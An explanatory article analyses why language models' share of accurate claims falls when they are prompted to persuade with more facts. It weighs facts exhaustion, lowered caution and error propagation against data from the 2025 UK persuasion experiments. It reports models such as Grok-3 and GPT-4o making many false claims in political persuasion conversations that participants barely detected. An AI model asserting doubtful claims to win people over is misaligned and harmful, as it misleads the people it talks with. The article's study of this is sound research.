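# Do language models run out of true claims when pushed to give more facts?

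## What is being counted: claims, errors and error rates

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned to write by predicting what comes next in huge collections of text. These models can argue for political positions, and researchers have begun to measure how much people's opinions change after talking with one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three large experiments of this kind in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They found that models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and that the instructions and training that increased the number of claims often reduced the share that were accurate.

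Why the share fell is an open question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that ran the experiments with several universities, suggested in *How do AI models persuade?* that as a model gives more information, it may use up the facts it reliably gets right and turn to less reliable claims (facts exhaustion). But a model could also produce more false claims simply by making more claims, each as likely to be wrong as before (the constant-rate account). Or the instruction to persuade could make all claims less reliable, early and late ones equally. These explanations predict different numbers, which are easy to confuse.

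### Models, prompts and post-training

Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, separates two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to improve the predictions. This step doesn't check whether the text is true. The model learns many facts because they help with prediction. But as Türkoğlu points out, a model that predicts text well is not automatically truthful. It can produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

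Post-training is further training after pretraining. It changes the model's weights to shape its behavior, such as how well it follows instructions. A prompt is text given to the model at the time of use, and it leaves the weights unchanged. If two prompts produce different error rates from the same model, whatever the model learned in training is still there, but the prompt has changed which parts of it appear in the output.

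The 2025 experiments varied both the prompt and the training. In some conversations, the prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, an information prompt told it to persuade with facts and evidence, preferably ones the user had not met before. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate conversations that had persuaded people, and reward modelling, in which a second model learns to predict how persuasive a reply will be. The first model then writes a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn, and the system sends the one with the highest predicted score. In the journal version of the paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues list reward modelling under post-training, although it can work by selection alone, without changing the weights of the model that writes the replies.

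### What counts as a claim

A fact-checkable claim is a single statement that someone could check against evidence. The annotators' guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) also require it to be specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. Advice, speculation about the future, and the interpretation often added at the end of a sentence do not qualify.

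Take an invented sentence about an invented town: "Eastmere opened a tram line in 2015 and car traffic fell by 12 percent, which shows what good planning can do." It contains two claims:

- Eastmere opened a tram line in 2015.
- Car traffic in Eastmere fell by 12 percent after the tram line opened.

The remark about good planning is opinion, so it does not count.

How finely to divide a text into claims is a matter of convention. *FActScore* (2023), an early scoring method of this kind, uses "atomic facts" because a sentence can be partly true and partly false. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) splits "Harry was born in London in 1980" into two atomic facts, one for the place and one for the year. By that standard, the tram line needs two entries, one for its existence and one for its date, and the Eastmere sentence has three claims. The extraction rules in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*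 (2025) also tend to produce small claims. Hackenburg and colleagues instead asked for claims "in their most complete form", with place, time frame and source still attached, so the tram line and its date would probably stay together.

Suppose the line really opened in 2016. Half the claims are wrong if a method splits the sentence into two claims, but only a third are wrong if it splits the same sentence into three. So two models with 20 percent error rates measured by different methods may not be equally reliable. Comparisons within a single method are much safer.

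The *Train for Truth* instructions tell the extractor to copy claims exactly as stated, including false ones. Otherwise, a model doing the extraction might correct the mistakes it is supposed to count. Hackenburg and colleagues left out anything very obvious or extremely well known. Such statements are nearly always true, so excluding them should make the measured error rate higher than the rate over everything the model wrote.

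Researchers also need a rule for deciding which claims are wrong. In the 2025 experiments, a model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated anything above 50 as accurate. Researchers studying long answers tend to check whether a chosen source supports each claim, and they call the supported share factual precision. *FactReasoner* (2025) includes an answer with 14 atomic units and a precision of 0.43, so 6 units were supported and 8 were not. The error rate is one minus the precision, here 0.57, though some of the 8 unsupported units may be true if the source doesn't cover them. Precision also doesn't measure how many facts an answer contains, so *FActScore* warns that a model that writes fewer facts may score higher.

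### Density is a count per conversation

In the persuasion studies, "information density" means the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes in a conversation (AISI calls this their "sheer volume"), not the number per hundred words, as the term suggests. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two turns or continue for ten, so a model that makes four claims in every message scores 8 with one participant and 40 with another.

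In a later experiment, the two meanings of "density" gave opposite rankings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared unrestricted AI persuaders with AI persuaders held to the message length and typing speed of human debaters. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words a message and made about 37 claims per conversation, while the restricted AI averaged 55 words and made about 12 claims. Conversations lasted about the same number of turns (6.5 and 6.4), so the unrestricted AI wrote very roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted AI 350. The unrestricted AI therefore made about three times as many claims per conversation but fewer per hundred words (roughly 2, against 3.4).

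The count of claims is arguably the better measure for testing whether a model runs out of true ones. If a model has a limited stock of solid facts on a topic, each new claim draws on that stock, however many words the model uses to state it. However, anything that lengthens a conversation, such as a talkative participant, also raises the count.

### Error count, error rate and marginal error rate

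Suppose a model makes 10 claims in a conversation and 1 of them is false. Under a different prompt it makes 30. Here are two ways that could go:

| | Claims | Errors | Error rate | Error rate among the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 10 | 1 | 10% | – |
| Long conversation, steady | 30 | 3 | 10% | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Long conversation, worse | 30 | 9 | 30% | 8 of 20, or 40% |

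In the steady case, the error count triples. A headline reporting three times as many false claims would be correct, even though no claim has become less trustworthy. In the worse case, the error rate triples and the error count rises ninefold.

The last column is the marginal error rate, the error rate among only the additional claims. Write $N_1$ and $E_1$ for the number of claims and errors in the short conversation, and $N_2$ and $E_2$ for the long one. Then the marginal error rate is

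$$m = \frac{E_2 - E_1}{N_2 - N_1}$$

Let $r_1 = E_1/N_1$ and $r_2 = E_2/N_2$ be the two overall error rates. The errors in the long conversation are the old ones plus the added ones, so $E_2 = N_1 r_1 + (N_2 - N_1)m$. Dividing by $N_2$ and subtracting $r_1$ gives

$$r_2 - r_1 = \frac{N_2 - N_1}{N_2}\,(m - r_1)$$

The fraction is positive whenever the model makes more claims, so the overall error rate rises exactly when the marginal rate is higher than the earlier average. In the worse case above, the fraction is 20/30 and the marginal rate is 30 points higher than the earlier average (40 versus 10 percent). Multiplying the two gives the 20-point rise in the table.

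The overall error rate can also understate how inaccurate the added claims are when there are few of them. If a model goes from 10 claims with 1 error to 12 claims with 2 errors, the overall rate rises only from 10 to about 17 percent, but the two added claims have an error rate of 50 percent.

The formula treats the long conversation as the short one with extra claims added at the end. But researchers usually compare separate conversations under separate prompts, and a model with the information prompt may make quite different claims from its first message on. Suppose the short conversation has 1 error in 10 claims and the long one has 9 in 30. The long one could have one error in its first ten claims and eight in the remaining twenty, or three errors in every ten. The marginal rate is 40 percent in both cases, but only the first pattern looks like running out of true claims. Occasionally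 the totals are enough to rule out the first pattern. If the long conversation had 4 errors in 12 claims, the marginal rate would be 3/2, or 150 percent. No set of claims can be 150 percent wrong, so the other ten must have got worse too. Otherwise, researchers have to look at the order of the claims to tell the two patterns apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation and then averaged those shares, leaving out conversations with no claims. This gives a short conversation the same weight as a long one. If one conversation has 5 claims and 2 errors, and another has 20 claims and 2 errors, their error rates are 40 and 10 percent, which average to 25 percent. The error rate across all the claims is 4 in 25, or 16 percent. Multiplying a published average number of claims by a published average error rate therefore gives only an estimate of the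 error count, and any marginal rate based on that count is also an estimate.

### How much of a rise in errors is volume

When errors go up, some of the increase may come from the model making more claims and some from the claims being worse. The total splits like this:

$$E_2 - E_1 = (N_2 - N_1)\,r_1 + N_2\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

The first term, volume, is the number of errors the added claims would have brought at the old rate. The second is the number of errors the higher rate adds across all the claims in the long conversation. In the steady case there are 2 additional errors, both from volume. In the worse case there are 8, with 2 from volume and 6 from the higher rate.

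The split could also be made by applying the new rate to the added claims and the change in rate to only the original ten. The worse case would then have 6 errors from volume and 2 from the higher rate, instead of 2 and 6. Using the old rate for the added claims is more useful here because the first term is then what the constant-rate account predicts, and the remainder is what that account cannot explain.

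### The reader who meets claims one at a time

A person chatting with a model decides whether to believe each claim as it comes, and the error count doesn't help much with that decision. In the steady case, a claim has a one-in-ten chance of being false in both the short conversation and the long one, so a reader has no reason to trust a claim from the long one less. This is true even though the chance of meeting at least one false claim rises from about 65 percent to about 96 percent, assuming that errors are independent. A reader who believes everything in the long conversation ends up with 3 false beliefs instead of 1, and 27 true ones instead of 9.

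In the worse case, each claim is on average three times as likely to be false, so the reader should be more doubtful. If the errors are concentrated towards the end, that doubt should grow as the conversation goes on. Even then, 12 of the 20 added claims are true, so a model can run short of facts it reliably gets right well before it runs out of true claims.

Readers seem to be bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Readers who can't spot the inaccurate claims can only rely on the overall error rate, which nobody in the conversation tells them.

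## Theory: why additional claims might be less reliable

Whether a model's error rate should rise as it makes more claims depends on where the errors come from. On the constant-rate account, it shouldn't rise. The model may be far more reliable on some facts than others, but if it states them in no particular order, its thirtieth claim is no more likely to be wrong than its first.

### Accounts of a rising error rate

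The facts exhaustion hypothesis holds that later claims are less reliable because the model has already used its more reliable ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and tested it on biographies written by GPT-4o.

Claim-type shift can raise the error rate even if the model's stock of facts isn't limited. An information prompt asks for evidence, which often means figures and named studies, and specific claims like these are easier to get wrong. "Traffic fell after the tram line opened" is true if traffic fell at all, but "traffic fell by 12 percent" is false if the real figure was 8. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of its general statements wrong and 25 percent of its figures. If figures make up a fifth of its claims, its overall error rate is 9 percent. If they make up three fifths, it is 17 percent, even though the model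 is no worse at either kind of claim. If the figures start in the first message, the error rate is already higher there.

According to the lowered-caution account, a model normally omits many claims in which it has low confidence, and an instruction or reward to persuade makes it include more of them. These claims can appear anywhere in the conversation.

Zhao and colleagues also considered two rivals to facts exhaustion. One is error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones because the model writes each sentence to fit the text so far. For example, a model that starts a biography with the wrong profession may then add made-up awards to match. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) gives some support for this, finding that replacing the first error in answers about little-known subjects halved the number of later errors. A false replacement worked as well as a true one, so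 the later errors seem to come from the model continuing its own wrong line rather than from the mere presence of a falsehood. The three models tested also usually lacked the correct answer, and this missing knowledge produced the first error, which propagation then multiplied.

Models may also become less accurate as their answers get longer, however much they know about the topic. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes an experiment in which one prompt asked for five facts. Accuracy fell steadily from the first fact requested to the fifth, and models generally did better when they answered the same questions separately. The prompt fixed the order, so the models couldn't have started with the facts they knew best. Later claims can therefore be less accurate for reasons other than running out of facts, even in a fairly short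 answer. The errors also came in runs, as we would expect from error propagation.

### The accuracy of the k-th claim

Let $p(k)$ be the probability that the $k$-th claim is true. After $n$ claims, the expected number of true ones is

$$T(n) = p(1) + p(2) + \dots + p(n)$$

and the expected accurate share is the average, $A(n) = T(n)/n$. This holds even if errors come in runs, because expected values add up whether or not the claims are independent. On the constant-rate account $p(k)$ is flat, and on facts exhaustion it falls as $k$ increases.

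Suppose, for example, that the $k$th claim has probability $p(k) = 1 - 0.02k$ of being true. The first claim then has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the chance falls by two percentage points with each further claim.

| Claims made | Chance that the latest claim is true | Expected true claims | Expected errors | Accurate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8.9 | 1.1 | 89% |
| 20 | 60% | 15.8 | 4.2 | 79% |
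| 30 | 40% | 20.7 | 9.3 | 69% |

The accurate share falls by 20 points between the tenth claim and the thirtieth, while the number of true claims more than doubles. Both happen because each additional claim adds its probability of being true, $p(n+1)$, to the expected number of true claims, but lowers the accurate share if that probability is below the average so far. The same arithmetic applies to the marginal error rate.

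So a model that is "running out" of true claims still produces some, but less and less often. In the example, about five of the last ten claims are still true. After claim 25, each new claim is more likely to be false than true, and under this formula true claims stop only at claim 50. A real curve would probably flatten before then, since plausible guesses are sometimes right.

Facts exhaustion, error propagation and the difficulty of handling long text would each make $p(k)$ fall, so the cause can't be identified from the decline alone. But under facts exhaustion, $k$ counts claims on a single topic, so $p$ should go back up when the model moves to a topic it hasn't yet discussed, no matter how long the text already is.

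Facts exhaustion also requires that the facts differ in reliability and that the model use the more reliable ones first. Suppose a model can make 30 claims about a topic, ten with a 98 percent chance of being right and twenty with a 60 percent chance. If it starts with the ten more reliable claims, the expected share of accurate claims is 98 percent after ten claims, 79 percent after twenty and 73 percent after thirty. If it picks at random, the expected share is 73 percent throughout. The claims are the same in both cases, so the decline comes only from their order. On a better-documented topic with 40 claims of the more reliable kind, the model could make 30 claims and the expected share would stay at 98 percent.

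### Facts that appear once in training

A well-developed theory explains why some facts are less reliable than others. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Unlike the answer to a sum, these facts can't be worked out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala assume generous conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and the model writes without a prompt. They show that the model will still produce falsehoods ("hallucinations") at a predictable minimum rate.

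The argument begins with how much the training data left out. If we set aside one training document at random, the chance that its fact appears in none of the others is exactly the share of documents whose fact appears only once. A new document from the same source should contain an unseen fact about equally often, which is known as the Good–Turing estimate. For example, if 20 percent of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the data, then roughly 20 percent of new documents will contain a fact missing from the training data.

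Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in the source text. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards good prediction. In the example, at least about 20 percent of a calibrated model's output has to be statements it hasn't seen, because the source produces them that often.

However, the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, they are all about equally likely to be facts, and that the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. So nearly all of that 20 percent comes out false. In symbols,

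$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents. The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as falsehoods outnumber facts by more.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents mention it, but they are more likely to get the birthday wrong for someone mentioned only in an obituary. In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,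 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship under controlled conditions. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time, and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40 percent, because it made the models overconfident about statements they had seen. The theory allows for this, since the minimum hallucination rate falls as miscalibration rises.

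Das and Srivastava (2026) simplify the condition in *Innovation*, where they define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under assumptions close to Kalai and Vempala's, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. They also show that more training data alone can't remove the errors as long as the model keeps innovating.

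A model's supply of well-supported facts therefore probably runs out gradually. Some facts about a topic appear in thousands of documents, more appear in a handful, and many appear in one or none. The supply should be large for the effects of smoking and limited for a small town's bus timetable.

Apart from the number of documents, it also matters whether a model can recall what it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. It found that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in the test but still often failed to recall them. Letting a model reason before answering recovered a substantial fraction of the facts it had otherwise failed to recall. So "stock" is better understood as what a model can reliably recall under a given prompt, which can run low while the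 weights still contain plenty of true facts.

Kalai and Vempala derive a separate minimum error rate for each type of fact, so claim-type shift should lead to more errors when a model moves towards types with many one-off facts. Their own example of invented references doesn't fit this account well. Most published articles appear in several places, so they see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models did invent them, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The one-off argument fits a figure from a little-read survey better than the title of a well-known study.

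### What the theory leaves open about order

None of these results shows that a model uses its best facts first. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, each document contains at most one fact, so there is no second claim to compare with the first. Kalai and colleagues add prompts but focus on single factual questions. Their framework can cover a biography by counting the whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood. A longer biography is then more likely to count as an error even if every claim is equally reliable, so the result can't distinguish running out of true claims from a constant error rate per claim. The calibration argument also applies most directly to models that have only been pre-trained, while the chatbots in the persuasion experiments had also been post-trained.

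Facts that the training text mentions more often plausibly come earlier in a model's answer, although the theorems don't show this. Suppose a model picks facts about a topic with probabilities proportional to how often the training text mentions them, and never repeats itself. A fact with nine times as many mentions as another will then come before the other 90 percent of the time. The model is also more likely to get frequently mentioned facts right, so the reliable claims would tend to come early even without the model tracking its own confidence.

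The information prompt in the 2025 persuasion experiments may weaken this link, because it was a request for facts the user was unlikely to know. A model that follows it should favour rarer facts from the first message, so its early claims should be less accurate than in an ordinary answer, and accuracy should decline less afterwards.

### Ranking claims and dropping the weakest

If a model's claims differ in reliability, and something can measure the difference, then removing the doubtful ones should make an answer more accurate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turned this into a procedure:

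1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. Remove every claim below a cut-off and merge the rest into a new answer.

The method sets the cut-off using answers that people have already checked. For each answer, it finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct. It then picks a cut-off high enough to cover, for example, 80 percent of the checked answers, with a small correction for sample size. For a new question from the same source, the filtered answer has at least an 80 percent chance of containing no false claim. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the method then removes many true claims.

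Mohri and Hashimoto's best scoring method had GPT-4 write five alternative answers and counted how many contained the same claim. On biographies, about 25 percent of GPT-4's original answers were free of claims they judged false or unverifiable. Filtering raised that share to about 80 percent and left around half the claims. These are shares of whole answers, so they look worse than accuracy per claim would. An answer with ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, has about a 60 percent chance of being entirely correct.

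This is the $p(k)$ curve with the claims sorted by confidence. A reader can choose a short answer with only the most confident claims or a longer one that includes less confident claims. The results support part of facts exhaustion, because claims within an answer differ in reliability and the model's own outputs help identify the weak ones. They don't show that models write their more reliable claims first, which facts exhaustion also requires. If models did so consistently, a claim's position would be a useful confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto scored claims by position, but only as a baseline alongside random scores, and they suggest the methods that rely on a language model for practical use.

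Others have since tried to build the filter into the model. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took biographies written by Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, removed the least confident facts until each text reached a target accuracy, and trained the model on the shortened versions. When the target was complete accuracy, the share of answers that met it rose from 0 to 23.6 percent. Prompting alone didn't help. The share of answers that were at least 80 percent accurate was 15.9 percent without any instruction and 14.8 percent when the prompt asked for information the model was 80 percent confident in. Gong and colleagues remark that people tend to start with what they are surest of and add less certain details when asked, but this may not be true of language models.

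Search doesn't remove the trade-off between quantity and accuracy. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the filter to answers based on several rounds of retrieval, and stricter targets generally leave fewer claims or an empty answer. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that decide what to look up. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) stresses that the results depend heavily on the scores. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cut-off to each prompt, which makes sense if a model makes many more doubtful claims on some topics than on others.

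### Lowered caution as a lower cut-off

A model has no explicit cut-off when it writes normally, but training can have much the same effect. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then costs nothing. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. With probability $q$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

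$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake costs nine points.

Rewarding a model for persuasion probably has the same effect as setting a low confidence threshold for its claims. Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments hardly noticed inaccurate claims, so a false claim may do little to make a model less persuasive. In the earlier example with $p(k) = 1 - 0.02k$, a model that only makes claims it is at least 80 percent sure of would make 10, assuming its confidence is accurate. With a threshold of 40 percent, it would make 30, and the expected number of errors would rise from 1.1 to 9.3.

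If the model still puts its best claims first, the first ten are as reliable as before and the errors build up later. If it mixes old and new claims together, about 31 percent are wrong from the start. The total numbers of claims and errors are the same in both cases. In the best-first case, lowered caution and running out of facts are compatible explanations, because the lower threshold explains why the model keeps going and the falling curve explains why the additional claims are worse. The two explanations can be distinguished only if the early claims get worse too.

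Under most of these explanations, more sources should help, but not equally. Sources that cover the topic add usable facts, and may supply the exact figures a model is more likely to need because of claim-type shift. They help less with lowered caution, since Kalai and colleagues note that scoring can still reward a guess when a search finds nothing reliable. Early errors can also spread during the search. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces this "domino effect" in AI systems that research a question online. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others occurred early in the process.

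The table compares a dense answer (one with many claims) to a sparser answer from the same model on the same topic. Each prediction assumes that only one account applies, though several could apply at once.

| Account | First few claims of the dense answer | Well-documented and obscure topics | Claim order | More sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | As accurate as in the sparse answer | Obscure topics may have more errors, but density makes no difference on either | No trend | May lower the error rate, equally for dense and sparse answers |
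| Facts exhaustion | As accurate as in the sparse answer | Accuracy falls sooner on obscure topics | Later claims are worse, with a recovery when the topic changes | Accuracy falls later, if the sources add reliable facts |
| Claim-type shift | Less accurate if figures and studies appear from the start | Larger rise in errors where figures are poorly documented | No trend within a type of claim | Large improvement if the sources contain the figures |
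| Lowered caution | Less accurate, unless the model still leads with its best facts | Larger rise in errors on obscure topics, where the model is unsure of more | Little or no trend if doubtful claims are mixed in | Fewer doubtful claims, but guessing continues where the sources have gaps |
| Error propagation | As accurate, until the first error | Worse on obscure topics, where the first error comes sooner | Errors come in runs after an early mistake | Fewer first errors, though a mistake made during the search can spread |
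| Strain of long text | As accurate as in the sparse answer | Similar decline on both | Accuracy falls with the length of the text, even after a change of topic | Could make things worse by adding text to process |

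## The 2025 UK persuasion experiments

Testing these accounts requires many claims from the same models under different instructions. The largest collection comes from the UK experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from these conversations, and 81 percent of the claims scored as accurate.

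### How the experiments worked

Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. One of the policies was cutting carbon emissions to net zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as cats or dogs.

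In most conditions, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. One was the information prompt, and another was a basic prompt with no set strategy. Five asked for a particular style: storytelling, debate-style argument, appeals to the person's moral values, appeals to what other people think ("norms"), or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the person's own views before arguing. The eighth described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

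The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. It also produced the most claims in every study. In Study 3, which used only commercial models, conversations under the information prompt averaged 21.8 claims. The debate, norms and free-choice prompts averaged 12 or 13, storytelling about 7, the basic prompt about 4, and the moral and deep canvassing prompts about 2.

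Models made more claims under the information prompt because they put more into each message, not because conversations were longer. In Study 3, they sent about 6.4 messages per conversation under the information prompt, with roughly 3.4 claims per message. Under the basic prompt, they sent about 6.9 messages, with roughly 0.6 claims per message.

### The same model under different prompts

Models differ in how much they know and how freely they assert things, so the most useful comparisons are within a single model. The paper's supplement gives the number of claims and the share that were accurate for several models, under the information prompt and under the other seven prompts combined. The last two columns below apply the earlier formulas to those figures. "Volume" is the part of the increase in errors that the constant-rate account predicts.

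| Study and model | Claims: other prompts | Claims: information prompt | Accurate: other prompts | Accurate: information prompt | Error rate among added claims | Share of added errors due to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.8 | 11.6 | 82% | 73% | 30% | 61% |
| Study 2, GPT-4.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | 70% | 56% | 53% | 56% |
| Study 3, GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 90% | 84% | 17% | 60% |
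| Study 3, GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% | 34% | 53% |
| Study 3, GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 78% | 62% | 46% | 47% |
| Study 3, Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% | 72% | 37% |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 9.4 claims per conversation under the other prompts, of which about 2.0 were wrong. Under the information prompt, it made 27.8, of which about 10.5 were wrong. That is 18.4 more claims and 8.5 more errors, a marginal error rate of 46 percent. At the error rate under the other prompts, the longer conversations would have had about 6 errors.

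The paper's main text gives only bounds for this model, with more than 25 claims under the information prompt and fewer than 10 otherwise. With exactly 25 and 10, the marginal error rate would be 49 percent, so about half of the additional claims were wrong either way.

The model was still far from running out of true claims. True claims per conversation rose from about 7.4 to 17.3 (or from about 8 to 15.5 using the rounded counts). Even Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, went from about 9.5 true claims to 15.8. But its errors rose from 3.5 to 19.4, so more than half of its claims under the information prompt were wrong.

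The share of accurate claims fell in all six comparisons, so the constant-rate account does not hold in any of them. But in four of the six, more than half of the additional errors would have appeared even if the error rate had stayed the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues stress that accuracy fell more for the most persuasive models than for the August 2024 GPT-4o, which lost only 5 points in Study 3. But the August version also added the fewest claims. Its error rate rose by about 0.6 points per added claim, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4.5, 0.9 for the March GPT-4o and 1.3 for Grok-3. Much of the gap between the three OpenAI models is therefore associated with how many claims they added, but Grok-3's error rate rose more even per added claim.

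### How reliable the calculated rates are

The calculated rates are estimates because the published shares of accurate claims are averages over conversations, not claims. These averages leave out conversations that contained no claims. Judging by the sample sizes, that excluded about a quarter of the Study 3 conversations under the other prompts and almost none under the information prompt.

The averaging matters most for the "other prompts" group, which mixes conversations that typically have two claims with conversations that typically have twelve. If the longer conversations were less accurate, the error rate per claim would be higher than the published average. If it was 25 percent for the March GPT-4o instead of 22, for example, the marginal error rate would be 44 percent instead of 46. The same problem could affect the information prompt. If the error rate per claim there was 42 percent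 instead of 38, the marginal rate would be 52 percent. The exact figures are uncertain, but for this model the distortion would have to be much larger to bring the marginal rate down to the original 22 percent.

Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. GPT-4.5 made almost the same number of claims in Study 2 as in Study 3, and both studies used the same set of issues. Yet the share of its claims that were accurate was 12 percentage points lower in Study 2 under the other prompts and 16 points lower under the information prompt. The August GPT-4o was also less accurate in Study 2. This shift is about as large as the effect of the information prompt, and its cause is unclear. Accuracy of 70 percent in one study and 80 percent in another may therefore be only weak evidence of a difference between the models. Within each study, the information prompt lowered accuracy for every model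 in the table.

### The most persuasive conversations

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining everything that made the models persuasive. They used a machine-learning method to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information about the participant would work best, then looked at the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average.

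These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent in the average conversation. That is about 6.8 errors per conversation against 0.9, so the 16.9 additional claims added about 5.9 errors, a marginal error rate of 35 percent. About 2.7 of those errors come from the larger number of claims and 3.2 from the higher error rate. Hackenburg and colleagues reported slightly different figures in an earlier preprint (22.1 claims and 29.7 percent inaccurate), which give a marginal rate of 34 percent.

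These figures are useful for judging what a determined campaigner might produce, but they are weak evidence about running out of facts because the two groups contain different models. The top 500 conversations probably came mostly from GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o, while the August GPT-4o and Meta's Llama models dominate the overall average. So some of the rise in errors comes from switching to a model that makes more errors anyway.

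### Could running out of facts produce these numbers?

The early claims could in principle have been as accurate as before, with all the additional errors coming later, because none of the marginal error rates in the table is above 100 percent. But the later claims would then have to be quite inaccurate.

Suppose that accuracy falls in a straight line, as in the earlier example, and that the prompt affects only how far along the line the model goes:

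$$p(k) = a - bk$$

The average accuracy over $n$ claims is then

$$A(n) = a - \frac{b(n+1)}{2}$$

The two published averages for each model are enough to estimate $a$ and $b$. For the March GPT-4o, $a$ is about 0.87 and $b$ about 0.018, so its first claim would have an 86 percent chance of being true and its 28th a 38 percent chance. That seems possible for a model that is short of good facts and has started to guess.

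For Grok-3, $a$ is about 0.91 and $b$ about 0.026. Its first claim would have an 89 percent chance of being true, but its 35th would have only a 2 percent chance. The 2 percent figure is hard to believe, since even a careless guess about British politics should be right more often than that. Accuracy could, instead of declining in a straight line, drop suddenly after about the 13th claim and then stay near 28 percent. But it seems more likely that the information prompt also made Grok-3's early claims worse.

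Making 28 or 35 claims also wouldn't necessarily exhaust a model's knowledge, since many of the issues, such as immigration, tuition fees and hospital waiting times, are among the most discussed in Britain. But the model needed facts that supported its assigned side, and the information prompt also asked for ones the participant was unlikely to know. A model may know hundreds of facts about high-speed rail but only a dozen that meet both conditions.

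A comment quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* explains the errors by saying that someone who needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones and have to include worse ones. But the information prompt never told the model how many facts to give, so a model with ten good facts could have stopped at ten and spent the rest of the conversation explaining them. Even if the good facts did run out, lowered caution or something like it must have made the model keep adding claims.

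### What else the information prompt changed

The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the information prompt caused both the higher number of claims and the lower accuracy. But the higher number didn't necessarily cause the lower accuracy, because the prompt changed several things at once, and any of them could produce errors.

The prompt included instructions to "lead with the most compelling evidence", to focus on new information, and to "cite specific studies and expert opinions". Asking for studies encourages a shift in the type of claim the model makes, and asking for new information favours rarer facts. Even if a model following both requests had made only five claims, they would probably have been less accurate than usual.

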